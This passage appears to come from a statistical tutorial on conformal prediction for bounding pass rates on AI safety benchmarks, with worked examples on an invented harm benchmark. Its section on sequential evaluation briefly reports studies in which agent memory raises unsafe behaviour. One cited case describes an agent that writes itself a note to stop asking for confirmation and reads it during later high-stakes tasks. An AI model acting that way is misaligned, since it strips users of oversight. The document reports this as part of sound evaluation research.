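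This is a valid conformal statement about a pass rate because the new template's rate on 20 variants is a future result that varies from template to template, unlike the overall pass rate. It applies only to a rate measured on 20 variants, because a rate measured on five would be noisier and wouldn't be exchangeable with the other 50 rates.

The overall pass rate can be far above the 50% bound. If a model passes half the variants of one template in ten and all the variants of the others, its overall pass rate is 95%. A confidence bound on that rate would approach 95% as the developer tested more templates. The 95% prediction bound for a new template would stay near 50% regardless, because one new template in ten has a pass rate of only 50%. A developer who worries about an attacker discovering a new kind of request may care more about the prediction bound.

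Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) generalize this type of guarantee in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*. With probability at least 1−δ, their prediction sets cover at least a fraction 1−α of the observations in a new environment. Hierarchical conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for a single observation from that environment. If each template is an environment and the prediction set is {pass}, the fraction covered is the template's pass rate, so the 95% statement above has α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

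For numerical scores, one of their methods takes a high quantile within each environment and then a quantile of those quantiles. Suppose the developer wants a harm threshold that has a 95% probability of exceeding at least 90% of a new template's responses. The developer takes the 19th smallest of the 20 ratings in each template, since ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, and then the 49th smallest of the resulting 50 values. The method requires exchangeable environments but no assumption about how observations within an environment are related. Double conformal uses the same construction with α/2 at each step, which is why its coverage for a single item is so far above the target.

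### The average over a batch of new templates

A developer planning a new release of the benchmark may want to predict the average pass rate over, say, ten new templates. Combining separate predictions for each template doesn't work well, because two 95% intervals are only guaranteed to both hold 90% of the time. Getting a 95% guarantee for the average of ten templates this way would require a 99.5% bound for each template, which takes at least 199 calibration templates.

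*Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration* (Luo and Zhou, 2024) treats the total over a group as one result. The score is the absolute difference between the group's actual and predicted totals, and the threshold comes from the usual rank. The guarantee requires the groups to be exchangeable. To apply this to batches of templates, the developer would randomly divide the old templates into batches the same size as the new one.

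Batching uses up templates quickly. According to *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024), dividing n calibration results into batches of m gives a trivial set whenever n is less than m(1/α − 1). Batches of ten templates with a 95% target therefore need at least 190 calibration templates. With 50 templates, the largest workable batch is two. The developer would form 25 random pairs and use the lowest pair average. Unless template A were paired with B or C, that average would be 62.5%, so two new templates would average at least 62.5% with probability at least 95%.

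Batch predictive inference, the alternative in the same paper, makes better use of small samples. It uses the possible positions of the new results among the old ones when all are sorted by size. If ten new templates join 50 old ones, there are C(60, 10), or about 75 billion, ways to interleave them, all equally likely under exchangeability. Before seeing the calibration results, the analyst chooses a set of these arrangements with a total probability of at least 95%. The analyst then finds the worst average for the new results that any arrangement in the set allows.

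Suppose the developer decides in advance to count how many new templates have a failure rate above the 45th-lowest among the old 50. In about 96.6% of the arrangements, the count is at most three. On the invented benchmark the 45th-lowest failure rate is zero, so at least seven of the ten new templates would pass on every variant. Even if the other three failed on every variant, the average pass rate would be 70%. The bound is loose, but dividing the templates into batches of ten would give no bound. A better choice of arrangements could tighten the bound, provided the developer chooses them without looking at the 50 pass rates.

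As a batch grows, its average approaches the overall pass rate, though bounding that rate directly is a different calculation.

Luo and Zhou also handle groups in which only some results are known. In their theorem, a fair coin assigns each item to the known or the unknown half. Their method then uses the known halves to estimate how far the total of each unknown half is likely to be from its prediction. A developer who can run only half of the variants in each template could use this method to predict a template's total over the other half.

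### When some results from the new template are in

Hierarchical conformal prediction predicts the first item from a new template and does not use any results the developer already has from it. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses those results. This is difficult because the analyst sets the number of results from the new template, while the old templates have their own numbers of results, so the groups of results are no longer exchangeable.

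Their method picks at random one old group that has more results than the new group, assigns its size to the new group, and drops the old group from the calibration set. The new group's known scores then enter the calculation, and the weight at infinity represents only its missing scores. Coverage is at least 1−α if the groups are exchangeable, each group's size is unrelated to the distribution of its results, and those results are independent draws from that distribution.

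Suppose the model has passed the first ten variants of a new template on the invented benchmark. Setting aside the donor leaves 49 old templates, and the new one brings the total to 50. If the donor is a perfect template, the weight on passes is (47.5 + 0.5)/50, or 0.96, and any other donor makes it higher. At α = 0.04, the set for the eleventh variant is {pass}, whereas the original method gave {pass, fail}.

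The guarantee still averages over templates. If the model had failed all ten of those variants, the weight on passes would be at least 47.5/50, and the set at α = 0.05 would still be {pass}, which makes little sense after ten failures in a row. Such templates are rare enough that average coverage doesn't suffer. To avoid such predictions, the developer needs a score that adapts to the new template. Mallick and colleagues use half of the early results from each group to adjust the prediction for that group, and the rest for calibration.

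In their simulations, this adjustment accounted for most of the benefit. With 20 reference groups of 21 results and a 90% target, the original method's intervals had a mean width of 33.5. When 20 results from the new group were available, the generalized method reduced the mean width to 26.7 without the adjustment and 13.6 with it. Coverage was about 89% in both cases, within sampling error of the target. At a 95% target, the original method had only ten calibration groups and always gave infinite intervals, while the generalized method gave finite intervals once 14 or more results were available.

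Mallick and colleagues also predicted incomes in areas of California from census data. Using 20 earlier responses from a new area shortened the intervals by 67%, and coverage was 93.8% against a target of 90%. The assumption about group sizes was only approximately true in this data.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

When each cluster consists of repeated answers to one prompt, the developer can require a stronger guarantee than marginal coverage, which only limits the average miss rate across prompts. Prediction sets with 95% marginal coverage might miss 5% of the answers to every prompt, or every answer to one prompt in 20.

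Lee and colleagues propose a variant called HCP² that limits the average squared miss rate to α², which penalizes misses concentrated on a few prompts. It works because two independent answers to a prompt with miss rate a are both missed with probability a². The method records the smaller score from every pair of answers to the same prompt and uses the 1−α² quantile of these values, with each prompt weighted equally and the usual weight at infinity. For any c above 1, a prompt's miss rate then exceeds cα with probability at most 1/c², whereas ordinary marginal coverage guarantees only a bound of 1/c.

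In a simulation with an α of 0.2 and a score that ignored large differences in noise, the original hierarchical method's intervals missed 20% of results on average. But the mean squared miss rate was 0.111, well above the target of 0.04. HCP² reduced this to 0.041, and its intervals were wider and missed 10% of results on average. When the score accounted for the differences in noise, the two methods gave intervals of similar width.

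The squared target requires many prompts. At α = 0.05, the threshold is infinite if there are fewer than 399 prompts. Suppose the invented benchmark had 50 prompts with 20 answers each, instead of 50 templates with 20 variants, and the same pattern of failures. HCP² would give {pass} at α = 0.2 but {pass, fail} at α = 0.15. HCP² also assumes that the answers to a prompt are independent given the prompt, so it doesn't apply if the model sees its earlier answers or the developer changes the system prompt partway through the run.

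## Weighted conformal prediction when items differ from the target

Hierarchical conformal prediction assumes that the designers write new templates in the same way as the old ones. But a developer may want a claim about a different population, such as one with a larger share of weapons requests than the benchmark. Two methods, both called "weighted conformal prediction", handle such differences by giving the calibration scores unequal weights. Likelihood-ratio weighting restores the full coverage guarantee if the developer knows how the target population differs from the benchmark. The fixed-weight method lets the developer choose weights in advance from a rough idea of which items are most relevant, but it only limits how far coverage can fall.

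### Weighting items by the target population

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration item by its likelihood ratio w(x), the probability (or density) of item x in the target population divided by its probability (or density) in the benchmark's population. For a new item x, the method has four steps.

1. Compute the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ as in split conformal prediction.
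2. Add up the ratios: W = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x).
3. Give each score Sᵢ the weight w(Xᵢ)/W, and give infinity the weight w(x)/W.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest value for which the weights at or below it add up to at least 1−α.

If every ratio is 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the ratios by the same constant doesn't change the result, so the developer only needs to know their relative sizes.

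The prediction set contains the result for a new item from the target population with probability at least 1−α, averaged over calibration sets. This guarantee requires independent items and correct ratios, and any item that can occur in the target population must also be able to occur in the benchmark's population. It also assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of items may change but the distribution of results for a given item may not. If the developer updates the model or the grader after calibration, this assumption fails, and reweighting the items can't fix that.

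To see why the method works, suppose someone sees all n+1 examples but doesn't know which one is new. If the data were exchangeable, each example would be equally likely to be the new one. Here, the probability is proportional to w, because an example typical of the target population is more likely to have come from it. The method uses these probabilities as its weights, so the new score is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1−α. This still holds when infinity replaces the unknown new score, as in the hierarchical method.

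Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. They resampled the test data to favour certain conditions and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the resampled results on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

They also estimated the ratios from the data by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is p/(1−p), up to a constant. Average coverage was 91.0% with each of the two classifiers they tried. One of them, a random forest, sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so they restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

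### Two hazard categories

Suppose 10 of the 50 templates in the invented benchmark ask about weapons and the other 40 ask about fraud. Templates A and B are about weapons and C is about fraud. The model then passes 175 of 200 weapons items (87.5%) and 795 of 800 fraud items (99.4%). For now, we treat the 1,000 items as independent draws from a population that is 20% weapons requests.

If half the requests in the target population are about weapons, each weapons item gets the ratio 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each fraud item gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The ratios of the 1,000 calibration items sum to 1,000, and the passes contribute 175 × 2.5 + 795 × 0.625 = 934.4 of that. For a new weapons item, the weight on passes is 934.4/1002.5, or 93.2%. This is below the 95% required at α = 0.05, so the prediction set is {pass, fail}, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction gave {pass}.

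The prediction set can also depend on the new item's category, because the weight at infinity depends on it. For a new fraud item, the weight on passes is 934.4/1000.6, or 93.4%. At α = 0.067, the set would be {pass} for a fraud item and {pass, fail} for a weapons item.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it with a common rule of thumb, the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of the squared ratios. If half the target is about weapons, the effective sample size is 1,000²/(800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²), or 640.

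| Weapons share of target | Reweighted pass rate | Effective sample size | Set at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.8% | 877 | {pass} |
| 20%, as in the benchmark | 97.0% | 1,000 | {pass} |
| 50% | 93.4% | 640 | {pass, fail} |
| 80% | 89.9% | 308 | {pass, fail} |

The effective sample size falls whether the share of weapons requests rises or falls. The noise experiment supports the rule of thumb. Coverage varied more between trials for weighted conformal prediction than for ordinary conformal prediction without a shift, but the two varied by almost the same amount when the ordinary method used only as many calibration points as the rule gave.

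The calculation needs only each category's share because it assumes that requests within a category have the same distribution in the benchmark and the target. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one hospital tells another only what fraction of its patients have a sensitive characteristic. The assumption would fail if the benchmark's weapons requests were explicit but real users disguised theirs.

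### When the weights are only roughly right

Developers seldom know the proportions of requests in real use, so they may have to guess them. If the guess is wrong, coverage falls short of 1−α by at most the total variation distance between the target population that the weights imply and the true one. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the two populations. Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès first proved this bound in 2021, and Barber and Tibshirani (2025) give it in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*.

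Suppose the developer assumes that 50% of requests are about weapons, but the true share is 60%. The distance is 0.1, so a 95% guarantee could fall to 85%. This lower figure allows for the worst possible pattern of scores. If the observed pass rates in the two categories were exact, the higher share of weapons requests would lower the overall pass rate by only 1.2 percentage points, from 93.4% to 92.3%.

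A developer who knows only a range for the share can avoid this loss. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues give readers the exercise of proving that coverage is at least 1−α if the analyst computes the threshold for every plausible set of ratios and uses the highest. In the invented benchmark, the set at α = 0.05 is {pass} for every weapons share up to 35%, so a developer who knew beforehand that the share was between 5% and 30% could use {pass}. But if the range is too wide, the highest threshold may give a set that includes every result.

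### Weights fixed in advance

Barber and colleagues designed the fixed-weight method for differences that the analyst can't describe exactly. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each calibration item a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for items that probably resemble the new one. The new item has weight 1. Dividing item i's weight by the total, 1 + w₁ + … + wₙ, gives its normalized weight w̃ᵢ. The threshold is again a weighted quantile, with the new item's weight placed at infinity.

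Let S be the list of all n+1 scores, including the new one, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same list after swapping the score of item i with the new score. For any joint distribution of the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(S, S⁽ⁱ⁾), summed over the n calibration items,

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, so every distance is zero and coverage is at least 1−α whatever the weights. Likelihood-ratio weighting lacks this protection. If the target population is the same as the benchmark's but the developer uses unequal ratios, the guarantee no longer holds.

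The proof compares a miss on the new item with a miss on each calibration item. A score is called extreme if it lies above the weighted quantile of all n+1 scores. The extreme scores have total weight at most α, by the definition of a quantile. The prediction set misses the new result only if the new score is extreme.

Swapping the new score with Sᵢ changes the probability of a miss by at most d(S, S⁽ⁱ⁾). In the swapped list, Sᵢ takes the new item's place and weight, which is at least wᵢ. Giving a score more weight can only move the quantile toward it, so if Sᵢ is extreme in the swapped list, it was also extreme in the original one. The probability of missing the new result is therefore at most the probability that Sᵢ is extreme in the original list plus d(S, S⁽ⁱ⁾).

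This inequality holds for every i, including the new item, for which the distance is zero. When we average the inequalities with weights w̃ᵢ, the first terms become the expected total weight of the extreme scores, which is at most α, and the second terms become the weighted sum in the theorem.

The bound depends only on swaps of single items, so it can be useful even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Suppose independent items alternate between pass rates of 49% and 51%. The alternation is easy to detect in a long enough list, but a swap of two results is hard to detect. In this case, the theorem limits the loss of coverage to four percentage points.

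Barber and colleagues tried the method on the Australian electricity data, predicting how much electricity two states transferred between them. They used 3,444 observations from two and a half years, multiplied the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time, and aimed for 90% coverage.

| Method | Coverage, original order | Width | Coverage, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
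| Fixed weights | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Fixed weights, and a model that favours recent data | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

After shuffling, coverage was close to the target for all three methods. In the original order, the weights recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Fitting the prediction model with similar weights made it more accurate, and the intervals became narrower than the ordinary ones.

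The improvement was smaller on voting data from the 2020 US presidential election. Barber and colleagues calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 counties elsewhere. They gave more weight to calibration counties whose 2016 population was similar to that of the county being predicted. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when the prediction model was also weighted, still below the 90% target. Weights can help only to the extent that the calibration data include cases similar to the new one.

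Choosing weights means balancing the loss of coverage against the size of the prediction set. Setting them all to zero eliminates the loss, but the set then includes every possible value. When conditions drift, weights that fall steadily with age are a natural choice. Other methods give sharper results for ordered data.

### The fixed-weight bound for clustered items

The theorem holds for any joint distribution, so it applies to a benchmark with templates. Suppose the new item comes from a new template, written the same way as the others and independent of them.

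If all variants of a template get the same harm rating and different templates never tie, the bound guarantees nothing. Swapping item i with an item from a different template changes the probability that the rating in position i matches the other variants of item i's template from 1 to 0, so the distance is 1 for every item. With equal weights, the theorem's lower bound on coverage is 95% minus 99.9%, which is below zero. The true average coverage in this case is 94.1%.

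Pass-or-fail results give a better bound because many swaps have no effect. Swapping two results changes the list only if one is a pass and the other a failure. If p is the failure rate, this happens with probability 2p(1−p), because item i and the new item are independent. The distance can't exceed this probability, so at p = 0.03 the distance is at most about 0.058. This lowers a nominal 95% guarantee by 5.8 percentage points, to about 89%.

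The exact distance depends on how much the other variants reveal about item i. Let π be the probability that item i fails, given the results of the other items in its cluster. Comparing the probabilities of each list before and after the swap gives

d(S, S⁽ⁱ⁾) = E|π − p|,

which is the average distance between this updated probability and the overall failure rate. If the items in a cluster are independent, π always equals p and the distance is zero. If they always agree, π is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the distance reaches its maximum of 2p(1−p).

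For clusters of two with a positive correlation ρ, the distance is exactly 2ρp(1−p). Both items fail with probability p² + ρp(1−p). Dividing by p gives π = p + ρ(1−p) when the other item fails, and similarly π = p − ρp when it passes. These values differ from p by ρ(1−p) and ρp. Weighting the differences by p and 1−p gives two terms of ρp(1−p), which sum to 2ρp(1−p). With p = 0.03 and ρ = 0.55, the loss is at most 3.2 percentage points.

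Larger clusters give more information about each template. If each template has its own failure rate and its variants are otherwise independent, the distance is at most the average gap between a template's rate and the overall rate. With the invented benchmark's observed rates, this gap is 5.6 points, close to the maximum of 5.8.

All these figures depend on p, the failure rate that the developer ran the benchmark to learn. If the true rate were 6% instead of the observed 3%, the maximum loss would be 11.3 points and the guarantee would fall below 84%. A developer who knew p would not need the 89% figure, because coverage for pass-or-fail items is never below the pass rate, 1−p, which is 97% when p is 3%. For any failure rate up to one half, 1−p is a better bound than 95% minus 2p(1−p).

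The bound is loose because it is based only on swaps of single items. Suppose the developer gives each item a fixed weight of 1/20. The 50 templates then have a total weight of 50, and after division each item has weight 1/(51 × 20) and infinity has weight 1/51. These are the same weights as in hierarchical conformal prediction, so the threshold is the same. The single-swap theorem guarantees about 89% coverage for this threshold at p = 0.03. The proof by Lee and colleagues guarantees 95% because it swaps whole templates, and it does not require p to be known.

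### Why weights add no independent information

A weapons item weighted at 2.5 counts as two and a half items in the calculation, but the developer has still tested it only once. Reweighting changes the population the benchmark represents but adds no evidence about any category.

Unequal weights and clustering each reduce the effective sample size by some factor. These factors multiply when all variants of a template have equal weight and both categories have the same correlation and variance. If half of the target items are about weapons, unequal weights reduce the effective sample size for an average from 1,000 to 640. Dividing by the design effect of 11.4 for clustering leaves about 56.

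A prediction set can be uninformative when the test has few weapons items. Suppose we randomly choose one variant per template, which leaves 40 fraud items and 10 weapons items. These are independent if the templates are. If 80% of the target is about weapons, each weapons item gets a ratio of 4 and each fraud item 0.25, and the 50 ratios add up to 50. For a new weapons item, the weight at infinity is 4/54, or 7.4%. This exceeds 5%, so the 95% prediction set is {pass, fail} even if the model passes every item.

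A developer who treated all 1,000 items as independent would put a weight of only 4/1004, or 0.4%, at infinity. If no items failed, the prediction set would be {pass}. Adding variants of the ten weapons templates would reduce this weight further and make the calculation look more secure, but the developer would need new weapons templates to get the missing evidence.

### Controlling a loss with non-exchangeable data

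*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* adds fixed weights to conformal risk control, which sets a filter's strictness to keep the expected loss at or below α. Let N be the sum of the weights w₁, …, wₙ. The method chooses the least strict setting for which

(N/(N+1)) × (weighted average calibration loss) + B/(N+1) ≤ α,

where B is again the largest possible loss. The loss must still be monotone. If A is the smallest possible loss, the expected loss on the next item is at most

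α + (B − A) × Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Z⁽ⁱ⁾).

Z is the list of complete examples, including their inputs, and Z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list after a swap. The factor B−A appears because changing a distribution by total variation distance d changes the average of a quantity between A and B by at most (B−A)d.

This version is hard to use with clustered items. Variants of a template have similar wording, so a reader could tell if one were replaced by an item from a new template. The distance is then close to 1, even if nearly every response is harmless, and the limit on the loss is too high to be useful. The bound of 2p(1−p) doesn't apply here because it uses only the pass-or-fail results.

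*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* also proposes a weighting rule that balances the loss of coverage against the need to spread weight over many items. Each weight decreases exponentially with the item's distance. For a steady drift over time, this gives the same kind of weights that Barber and colleagues used for the electricity data. The distances are usually unknown, so the developer has to estimate or bound them.

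### Valid weights for any known distribution

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that weights with a full 1−α guarantee exist for every joint distribution that has a density f. As before, suppose someone sees the n+1 examples without their order. The correct weight for example zᵢ is the probability that it came last:

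(sum of f over all orderings with zᵢ last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Under exchangeability, f is the same for every ordering, so each weight is 1/(n+1). If the examples are independent and only the last one comes from a different population, the formula gives likelihood-ratio weights.

In general, the formula requires the complete joint distribution, and a developer who knew that distribution would already know the pass rate. It also requires up to (n+1)! evaluations of f, a number with 2,571 digits for 1,000 calibration items.

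Even when the weights are easy to compute, they may give a useless set. Take the earlier example of three items, where the first two always agree and the third is unrelated. Suppose the first two pass. If the third fails, the only possible ordering of the two passes and one failure is pass, pass, fail, so the failure gets all the weight and the set for the third item must include "fail". The set is {pass, fail} at every α below 1. Ordinary split conformal prediction would give the failure a weight of 1/3 and exclude it at α = 1/3.

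The same problem arises in a large benchmark if variants of a template get nearly identical ratings. The one rating without near-copies almost certainly belongs to the new item, so it gets nearly all the weight, and the prediction set includes almost every value. Hierarchical conformal prediction can give an informative set because it compares the new template with the old ones, instead of weighting each rating by how likely it is to be the new item's.

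Prinster and colleagues intend the theorem as a starting point for practical methods, which they derive in three steps:

1. State what is known about how the data arise.
2. Write the joint density as a product, separating the factors that depend on the order of the data from those that don't.
3. Cancel the factors that don't depend on the order, and compute or estimate the rest.

They applied this procedure to algorithms that choose each new data point based on earlier results. The unknown distribution of results given inputs cancels out of the weights, leaving only the probabilities with which the algorithm chose each input, which its designers know. Exact weights still take too much computation after many choices, so the practical version uses only the most recent choices.

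In simulated protein-design tasks with a neural network, the version that used the three or four most recent choices kept coverage at or above the target for all ten steps, while ordinary split conformal prediction fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinite. An evaluator who picks benchmark items at random, with probabilities that depend on earlier results, could use the same approach if they record those probabilities and if the model's response to an item doesn't depend on the order of testing.

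## Items evaluated in sequence

The items in some evaluations have a natural order, unlike the templates in a benchmark. An agent may remember earlier tasks, a company may test the same model every day, and a tester may choose each prompt after seeing the last result. Split conformal prediction often keeps nearly the right average coverage for ordered data if results far apart in the sequence are almost independent.

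### When order matters

An agent that keeps notes between tasks may behave differently on its 500th task than on its first. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved agents' memories at several points in a series of ordinary tasks, then tested the agents with each saved memory on the same prompts. They counted a violation only if the unsafe content came from memory and the same model answered safely without memory. The violation rate tended to rise as the memory grew. When they shuffled the earlier tasks, the results suggested that the memory's content mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

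On 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, violations accumulated for agents with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Without the fixed prompts, a rising failure count could not have been attributed to memory.

Task order can also affect how well agents perform. *Evo-Memory* (2025) reports that the results of several memory methods varied substantially depending on the order of easy and hard tasks.

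If the developer clears the memory before each item, the order of the items doesn't matter. Otherwise, 1,000 items run with one growing memory form a single history, and a claim about new deployments needs several separate histories. Tasks run with the same saved note likewise form a single cluster. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), for example, during a minor coding task, a user tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent writes itself a note that it can read during later high-stakes tasks.

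In long conversations, each turn depends on the previous ones. *TRACE* (2026) distinguishes the average unsafe rate per turn from the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response. If 1% of turns are unsafe and each conversation has ten turns, that share can range from 1%, if every turn in the affected conversations is unsafe, to 10%, if no conversation has more than one unsafe turn. Multiplying together the lower bounds on safety for each turn gives a valid lower bound for the whole conversation, but *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that this bound falls exponentially with the number of turns. A bound of 99% per turn becomes 90% after ten turns and 61% after 50. Scoring each conversation as one item is simpler.

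In daily monitoring, a model's score may also depend on when it is tested. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no overall drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series and together moved the score over a range of 0.14. The study covered only one model and one problem. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1's average results were fairly stable over five days, but that is too short a period to reveal a weekly cycle. If such cycles exist, a developer who tests only on Monday mornings estimates the pass rate for that time of the week, and running more items then won't show how it differs at other times.

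### Dependence that fades with distance

Suppose a system has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. The current state predicts the next one well but is almost useless for predicting the state 20 steps later. Statisticians call this fading of dependence "mixing".

The mixing coefficient β measures how much dependence remains between two stretches of the series a given number of steps apart. It is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. In this example, β is about 0.006 at 20 steps. If the system stays in its state with probability 0.999, β is still 0.07 at 1,000 steps. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps at which β becomes negligible.

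Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that ordinary split conformal prediction still works approximately if the series mixes and is stationary (a stretch of results has the same distribution whenever it starts). Coverage loss is of order √(mixing time/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the distribution drifts, their bound has an extra term for the total variation distance between the new item's distribution and that of a randomly chosen calibration item.

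In their simulations with a 90% target, coverage dropped noticeably only under extreme dependence. With a noisy two-state system, it fell below 88% only when the probability of staying in the same state reached 0.999. With a series in which each value is λ times the previous one plus noise, coverage was above 89% for λ up to 0.99, but fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999.

*Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) gives a sharper bound that helps explain these small losses. It begins with a moving-average experiment in which the prediction model is perfect, the score is the absolute error, and each error is the sum of t+1 random shocks. Neighbouring errors share t of these shocks, while errors more than t places apart share none and are independent. Averaged over a million trials per setting, coverage fell short of 90% by an amount that looked proportional to t/n.

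Their theorem confirms this pattern. For a stationary series and a score function fixed in advance that uses only the current item, coverage is at least

1 − α − (τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ)),

where the analyst can choose whichever gap τ gives the best bound. In the moving-average experiment, β(t) is zero, so the loss is at most t/(n+1). With n = 1,000 and t = 20, coverage is at least 88.0%. The earlier rate, √(t/n), would be about 14 percentage points before constants and logarithms.

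The proof uses what Barber and Pananjady call switch coefficients. Take ten scores, of which the tenth is the new one, and compare two shortened lists:

- scores 1, 2, 8, 9, 10
- scores 9, 10, 1, 2, 3

Both lists leave out five scores and consist of two unbroken stretches, but the first ends with the new score and the second with score 3. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. It is small when dependence weakens over the gap, because most scores have the same neighbours in both lists. Leaving out τ scores lowers coverage by at most τ/(n+1), because removing a few scores barely changes a quantile.

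The single-swap bound for fixed weights is weak here because the swap moves a score away from its neighbours. In the moving-average example with t = 20, adjacent errors usually differ much less than distant ones. A score swapped in from far away therefore stands out, and comparing it with one neighbour is enough to show that the total variation distance is at least 0.4. With equal weights, the swap bound guarantees less than 50% coverage, while the switch bound guarantees 88%.

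Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary series for which the loss is at least (1−α)/4 times their bound. At a 90% target, therefore, no general bound in terms of τ and β could be more than about 4.5 times smaller than theirs.

Mixing is sufficient for good average coverage but not necessary. In the example of the safety filter that installs correctly nine times out of ten, all results from one installation are identical, so β is 0.18 at every distance. Coverage is still 100%, because the results are exchangeable and every switch coefficient is zero.

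### Why these bounds fail for templates

Dependence within a template doesn't fade with position, so the first variant is as closely related to the twentieth as to the second. If the developer runs the invented benchmark in random order, variants of the same template are scattered throughout the run, and no gap of practical length separates them. Running the items template by template doesn't make the series stationary, because the template changes at fixed places.

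Switch coefficients don't help with a new template either. Suppose all variants of a template get the same harm rating and the items are in random order. The new item's rating has no copies, while almost every other rating has 19. A list that ends with an old rating is easy to tell from one that ends with the new rating unless most of the scores are left out, so the bound guarantees essentially nothing. Hierarchical exchangeability, which ignores order, still guarantees average coverage of at least 93.2% for the ordinary 95% threshold.

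### How much observed coverage varies

A company that monitors a model sees the fraction of results its prediction sets covered over some period, such as a month. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, call this fraction the realized coverage and study how far it can stray from the target by chance. With n calibration results and m later ones, all independent, its standard error is approximately

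√(α(1−α) × (1/n + 1/m)).

For a 90% target and 1,000 results in each period, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A realized coverage of 87% would then look suspicious, because it is more than two standard errors below the target.

For dependent results, Zhai and colleagues replace α(1−α) with the covariances between whether one item is covered and whether another is, summed over all time gaps. This sum plays the same role as the design effect for clusters. They estimate it by dividing the calibration period into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them. If dependence doubles the standard error, a result of 87% is unremarkable.

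Coverage tests that ignore dependence raise too many false alarms. In two simulated series with over 500,000 results in each period, tests that should have rejected correct coverage 5% of the time did so 16% and 32% of the time. On real forecasts of electricity demand in New England, coverage was about 91.2% against a 90% target. The test that assumed exchangeability rejected the 90% target, but a test that allowed for dependence did not.

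The problem is much worse when correlations between results fade very slowly. Zhai and colleagues simulated a series in which the sum of the correlations over all gaps is infinite. With about a million results in each period and a 90% target, the middle 95% of realized coverage values ran from 84.3% to 94.0%. For independent results, the range would be 89.9% to 90.1%. The typical error in their series shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.2), where n is the number of results, so halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for independent results. The errors also aren't normally distributed, so correcting the standard error isn't enough, and they estimate the whole distribution from blocks of the series.

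Weekly averages barely changed in the GPT-4o data, so they show no sign of such long memory. The theory also assumes a stationary series, and a model update would violate that assumption.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data arise. Their method adjusts the error rate used to compute the threshold after each result:

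αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the result and 0 if it covered it, and γ is a step size, which they set to 0.005. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the next set larger. With a 95% target, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and each covered result raises it by 0.00025, so 19 covered results offset one miss.

Suppose the developer applies this to the 1,000 harm ratings, keeping the calibration set fixed:

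| Step | αₜ | Rank of threshold | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05000 | 951 | Covered |
| 2 | 0.05025 | 951 | Covered |
| 3 | 0.05050 | 951 | Missed |
| 4 | 0.04575 | 956 | Missed |
| 5 | 0.04100 | 960 | Covered |
| 6 | 0.04125 | 960 | |

Over T steps, the fraction of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). This holds because αₜ stays between −γ and 1+γ. If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every value and can't miss, so αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. The total change in αₜ is γ times the sum of α − errₜ over all steps, so that sum is bounded too. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to safety, notes that this result assumes the analyst doesn't clip αₜ to a fixed range.

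With the values above, the bound is 191/T. After 1,000 results, it allows a miss rate of up to 24%, and guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of 5% takes 19,100 results. The actual miss rate can be much closer to the target than the bound guarantees. When Gibbs and Candès predicted US county vote totals in order of time zone, a fixed threshold lost coverage at each change of zone, while the adaptive threshold kept coverage close to the 90% target.

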